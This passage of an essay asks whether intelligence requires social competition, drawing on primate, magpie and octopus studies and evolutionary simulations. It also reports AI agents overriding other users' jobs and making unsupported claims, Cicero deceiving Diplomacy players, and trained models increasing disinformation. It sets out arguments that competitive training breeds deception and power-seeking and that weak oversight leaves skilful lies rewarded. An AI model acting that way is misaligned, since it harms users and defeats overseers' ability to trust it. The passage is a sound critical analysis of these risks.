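A bystander may hold back from embarrassment, or assume that someone else has already called for help. The programmers may just have been following instructions. Each had a module to write, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible. This explains less well why telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, while making one programmer responsible usually helped, especially with a written safety specification. If the agents were only following instructions, telling all of them should have worked too. A more practical explanation is that programmers who finish early cannot test a system that the others are still writing.

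*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their computing jobs. Teams that could exchange messages did worse than a single agent serving everyone. With Claude Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the best possible result and the single agent 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

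Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement, which looks a little like the aggression in Gathering. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per session on average, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. The budget was equally tight for all of them, so scarcity alone cannot explain the behaviour. How the companies built or trained the models must also have mattered.

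In another environment, agents acting as personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. They often overrode one user's request, and in more than half of the sessions with the two Claude models, agents made unsupported claims about people. Part of the failure was due to timing rather than selfishness or dishonesty, because the agent that placed the order had often not yet received the message containing the request. When the researchers reran failed sessions with Opus 5 and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in an unchanged rerun.

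Clearer instructions made a large difference too. In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents booked an urgent patient in time, and rebooked the patient whose appointment was moved to make room, in 71% of cases. When the researchers told them not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the rate rose to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Since three instructions prevented most of the failures, a strong competing motive is unlikely to have caused them.

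Both studies test what goes wrong in teams and what helps, but neither tests where the behaviour comes from. Language models have learned from human writing full of job descriptions, office politics and people who assume that someone else will deal with a problem, and have then been trained further to follow instructions. Paliskara and colleagues found large differences between models but did not trace them to a particular stage of training. Researchers could do this by giving the same team task to one model after it had learned only from text, again after instruction training, and again after practice in teams. If the model already neglected shared problems at the first stage, the habit would probably have come from human writing, but if it did so only at the last, practice in teams would be a much better explanation.

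## Does intelligence need social competition, and what risks would come with it?

A strong version of the case for autocurricula holds that machines can become intelligent only by competing with one another. It needs four premises:

1. Social life was the main reason that animals evolved intelligence.
2. Competition was the part of social life that mattered.
3. No other pressure could have had the same result.
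4. A machine has to acquire intelligence in the way that animals did.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe social interaction as one path to human-like AI, but not the only one. The stronger claim that intelligence requires social competition still matters for safety because, if it were true, developers could not build intelligent machines without accepting whatever risks competitive training brings.

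### Group size or diet?

Dunbar first linked neocortex size to group size using 38 primate genera, or groups of related species. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of 144 species and found that diet predicted brain size, while several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Finding fruit may require a better memory, and fruit also supplies more of the energy a large brain uses.

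Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality was associated with absolute brain and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. In their own analysis, neocortex size predicted group size. This fits the idea that large brains make large groups possible at least as well as the idea that large groups favour large brains.

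Most earlier studies also assumed that a species' brain adapts immediately when its diet or social system changes. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used a method that allows adaptation to take millions of years, and found that both factors affected brain size across 128 primate species. More complex social life led to larger brains, and a diet of leaves led to smaller ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation left after accounting for body size.

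*Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 effect sizes from 103 animal studies and found similar support for the hypothesis whether researchers had measured brains or tested cognition. But most of the studies concern primates, other mammals and birds, and results differ between groups. *Why big brains?* (2021) linked brain size to both diet and sociality in primates, but only to ecology in carnivores. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (2022) found strong social effects, but their direction gave little support to the classic social brain hypothesis. Social life probably contributed to animal intelligence, but this evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

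### Do rivals make an animal cleverer?

A closer parallel to training an agent would be an individual animal becoming cleverer by growing up among others, which comparisons between species cannot test. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton et al., 2018) looked for this effect in 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The magpies had to reach around a barrier, learn which colour of lid hid food, learn the opposite rule, and remember which of ten wells held food. Birds from larger groups needed fewer trials, although none of the tasks involved another bird. The paper reports that differences in food intake, body size and fear of new objects could not explain the result.

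In *Smarter through group living?*, Smulders (2018) points out that this claim concerns development, not natural selection. He also asks whether the birds differed in cognition or in motivation, since a more motivated bird might also need fewer trials.

Later work on fledglings supports an effect on development. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025), group size predicted performance 300 days after the birds left the nest, but not at 100 or 200 days. The number of group members that had been aggressive towards a fledgling predicted performance even better, as did the number whose calls it responded to. A young magpie might therefore learn from other birds' aggression, but it might also learn from listening to them.

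Other results do not fit a simple link between cognition and rivalry. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (2026) found no relation between magpies' cognition and how often they interacted with neighbouring groups or other species. It also cites an earlier study in which birds involved in aggression with more members of their group did worse. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports similar theory of mind in species with relaxed and strict societies, although competition is presumably harsher in the strict ones. There is therefore stronger evidence that company helps cognition than that competition does.

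### Large brains without company

Octopuses have large brains for invertebrates, use tools and solve problems, yet they live mostly alone and often die after breeding once. Many cephalopods (the group that also includes squid and cuttlefish) eat members of their own species, which makes lasting social bonds difficult.

Basava and colleagues compared 79 cephalopod species and found that those living on or near the seafloor tended to have larger brains. This association was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The same was true when only the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish were compared, so the result did not depend on including solitary octopuses.

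Basava and colleagues tested a prediction from an existing model of brain evolution. In the model, a larger brain uses more energy but stores more knowledge, which helps an animal survive. Animals come to rely on learning from one another in a narrow range of conditions. In most conditions they learn mainly by trial and error, and large brains can still evolve if skill brings in enough extra food. The cephalopods fit this prediction because shallow seafloors are varied and rich in food, but a correlation cannot show that the habitat caused the large brains.

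Octopuses are good evidence that a complex brain does not require a complex society, but weaker evidence that it does not require adapting rivals. Fish have hunted them and competed with them for millions of years, and octopus camouflage is probably a product of that arms race. Octopuses have also not built up knowledge over generations as humans have, so human-level intelligence may still require something they lack.

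### Simulations that vary the pressure

Researchers can test the hypothesis more directly by evolving artificial brains under different conditions. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 small neural networks that played repeated social dilemmas. Mutations could add or remove neurons, including some that stored memories of earlier rounds, and each neuron lowered a network's fitness.

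In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earned 6 each per round and two defectors earned 2 each. When only one player defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1. An example is a ten-round game between a player that always defects and a "tit-for-tat" player, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
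|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 60 | 19 |
| A constant defector earns | 25 | 20 |

When everyone else defects, a player that uses memory loses a point. Once there are a few tit-for-tat players, they can meet each other, and each then earns 35 points more than a defector would against the same opponent. But when everyone cooperates, a player that always cooperates earns 60 points, the same as a tit-for-tat player, and needs no neurons to do it. Players that always cooperate then spread, and defectors return to exploit them.

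The simulations went through cycles of this kind for 50,000 generations. Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. In some conditions, clever strategies also strengthened selection for more cleverness, much as in Humphrey's ratchet. One family of strategies cooperated at first and then defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average.

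This is good evidence that social dilemmas can favour larger networks even when size is penalised. It cannot show that such dilemmas are necessary, because McNally and colleagues did not give any networks a hard problem to solve alone. The number of neurons also measures only how complex a network's behaviour could be, not how sensible it is.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, compared social and solitary problems in one model. A simulated female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain stores skills that help her get food in four kinds of challenge. They varied the share of each kind and looked for the mixture that produced adult human brain and body sizes.

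| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Finding food alone | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | Finding food together | 30% |
| Against another individual | Outwitting a rival | 0% |
| With a partner against another pair | Two outwitting two | 10% |

In the simulations, cooperation made brains smaller because an individual could rely on her partner's skills. Competition could start an arms race in brain size, but it did not produce a stable brain of human size. If two rivals both double their skill, each still wins half of their contests but needs more energy to maintain a larger brain. When competition was too frequent, growing a brain was no longer worth the energy, and the simulated females put their energy into reproducing early instead.

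For a human-sized brain to evolve in the model, individuals who were already skilled also had to keep getting more food as their skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible by giving a young person more to learn than anyone could discover alone.

The 60% figure is the value that best reproduced brain and body size, not a measurement of how early humans spent their time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, know of no data to check it against. They found that the model reproduces much of the timing of human growth but gives an implausible history for *Homo habilis*, whose predicted brain mass fluctuates between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. They have not yet compared the model systematically with alternatives.

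A more basic limitation is that skill in this model only helps individuals get food. Humphrey's theory covered social success of every kind, including advantages in mating, which the model cannot represent because its population consists of females that reproduce without males. The model gives a reason to doubt that fights over food enlarged the human brain, but it is much weaker evidence about competition for mates or status.

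*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a later version of the model, in which selection did not favour brain size directly. Only the number of mature ovarian follicles, which release eggs, affected fertility. Difficult surroundings and long-lasting benefits from learning tied that number to brain size during growth, so large brains evolved as a by-product.

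Social life might let brains shrink, as human brains seem to have done after people settled in large farming communities. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated robots to make the activity of their artificial neurons as varied as possible. Pairs of two-neuron robots that could hear each other did about as well as solitary robots with three neurons.

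However, the robots had no task, and varied activity is not the same as intelligence. The solitary robots also received no input. In earlier work by the same group, a robot whose partner did not respond to it could also develop complex activity, so the advantage may come from having something to sense. With ten runs of each kind, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equal.

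### What our own history can show

Humans evolved in competitive social groups and are the only species known to have developed science. Even without other difficulties, this single case would be weak evidence that social competition is necessary for that kind of intelligence. Suppose 60% of the lineages capable of producing it are social simply because social animals are common. The probability that a species with such intelligence had a social history would then be 0.6 if that history made no difference and 1 if it were essential. The human case therefore only slightly favors the view that it is essential.

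People cannot judge how reliably evolution produces intelligence from the fact that it produced them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make this point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they examine the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence if blind evolution could. Whether evolution leads to human-level intelligence on one suitable planet in ten or only one in a billion, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect. Because of it, even if social competition did make humans intelligent, a simulation of it might fail a billion times before it succeeded.

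The size of the effect depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist, so in a large enough universe both hypotheses predict the same experience. Under the self-indication assumption, existing at all favours hypotheses with more observers, and therefore the hypothesis that intelligence evolves more easily.

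Shulman and Bostrom also consider animals outside the human line of descent. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopus intelligence is less subject to the selection effect. This makes octopuses useful evidence despite their distance from humans, although they evolved on the same planet, which may be unusually favourable to intelligence.

### Did language models inherit the results?

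Language models write software, hold conversations and solve hard mathematical problems. As far as developers have described the training, these abilities came mainly from predicting human text, then from training on instructions, human ratings and problems whose answers a program can check. A single network can acquire them without competing against another agent, and the experiments with SPIRAL and GameSmith added self-play to models that had already learned from text. The premise that machines must become intelligent the way animals did therefore looks false.

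Social competition may be unnecessary for intelligence, or the models may have absorbed its results through their training data. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that human cultural evolution generated the data used to train the most capable algorithms, and they trace that evolution to people competing, cooperating and learning from one another. For example, a model that explains how to negotiate a contract is drawing on centuries of human negotiations.

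Under both readings, a new learner can become capable without competing, now that human writing exists. The readings differ on what it took to produce that writing, and experiments that use it cannot settle the question because no solitary species has written anything to compare it with. Researchers could test whether a model needs to read about social life by removing novels, gossip and political history from its training data, but the remaining text, even a geometry textbook, would still have been written by members of a social species.

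Human writing preserves the results of teaching, shared work and solitary study as well as competition, so an AI that inherited its abilities from that writing would not show that competition was essential. González-Forero and Gardner's model of human brain-size evolution also gives culture a larger role than rivalry.

The inheritance reading is stronger for discoveries that nobody has yet written down. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues look to other agents for the missing data, but their own example, the double-slit experiment, tested how light behaves. Scientists may run such experiments partly to beat their colleagues, but the data still come from observing the light. A model that can run experiments, or have a program check its proofs, can also get new information without an opponent.

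### Would competition teach deception?

If machines can become intelligent without competing, the dangers of competitive training are a reason to use it sparingly. In essays from 2020, including *Safety via Selection for Obedience*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo considered what might happen if advanced AI emerged from many agents interacting in an open-ended world. Much of the pressure on the agents would come from one another instead of from the reward their designers wrote. An agent that misleads its rivals will often beat an honest one, and resources and influence are useful against almost any opponent, so training would strengthen deception and the pursuit of power even if nobody intended it.

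Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes AI that seeks power as a means to another goal from AI that seeks it for its own sake. Competition could lead to either. If gaining control helped an agent in every game it played, it might come to seek control in situations where nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

Hide-and-seek supports the first part of this argument, since the hiders learned to lock away the seekers' tools, and even to wall the seekers in, without any direct reward for doing so. But they learned these tactics for one arena, and nobody has shown that the tactics became a general desire to control others. Capture the Flag agents stayed close to their teammates midway through training, but this behavior faded when it stopped being useful.

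Language lets an agent deceive in a more familiar way. Meta's 2022 program Cicero reached human-level performance at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) describe in *AI Deception* how, playing France, it agreed with Germany to attack England, promised to protect England, and then told Germany that England trusted it. Cicero learned from human games as well as self-play, so competition between programs was not the only possible source of this behaviour.

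*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, tested the effect of training more directly. Language models competed for the approval of simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Training increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, it increased vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, it increased engagement by 7.5% and nearly tripled disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

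These results are a good reason to worry about rewarding models for winning people over. It is less clear from them whether rivalry itself is a problem, because a lone seller might also learn to exaggerate if training rewarded it for every sale. Training a model on the same audience without a competitor would separate the two explanations. In *Worse Together*, some agents interfered with other users' jobs even though the researchers had given them no competitive training, so avoiding such training does not guarantee good behaviour. If models learned human abilities from text, they may also have learned human forms of deception from it.

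### Can designers select for cooperation?

The natural reply to Ngo's argument is that designers, unlike nature, can choose what to reward. In the apple-picking games of Wang, Hughes and colleagues, selection favoured concern for others when a shared reward network was scored by the whole group's earnings. Ngo proposed changing the structure of the training so that, for example, some agents succeed by carrying out other agents' instructions, which might select for obedience instead of ambition.

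Cooperation within a team can make the team more dangerous to outsiders. In the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, the hiders worked together to shut the seekers out. Where agents' interests only partly overlap, as in the dilemmas McNally and colleagues studied, selection can also favour agents that cooperate just long enough to win trust.

Penalties for dishonesty help only if someone detects it. Suppose that a successful lie earns an agent 4, that a detected one costs it 12, and that an overseer detects a share *d* of all lies. Lying pays if

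4(1 − *d*) > 12*d*,

which means whenever *d* is below 0.25. An overseer who catches half of the lies makes honesty the better policy on average. But the agent still gains from any particular kind of lie that the overseer catches less than a quarter of the time, so training can remove the clumsy lies and leave the skilful ones. Designers would do better to remove the reason to lie, for instance by giving agents the same goal, than to rely on punishment alone.

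Removing every conflict might also remove some of the pressure to improve. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, individuals with capable partners needed smaller brains. Losing that pressure would not be a serious difficulty for language models, because a developer can get most of a model's ability from text and problems it solves alone, and then use cooperative training to teach it how to work with others.

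AI products still compete with each other even if their models were trained without rivals. Companies keep the models that attract customers and drop the rest. If users prefer a flattering or overconfident model to an honest one, the market can favour some of the same behaviour that El and Zou found using simulated audiences.
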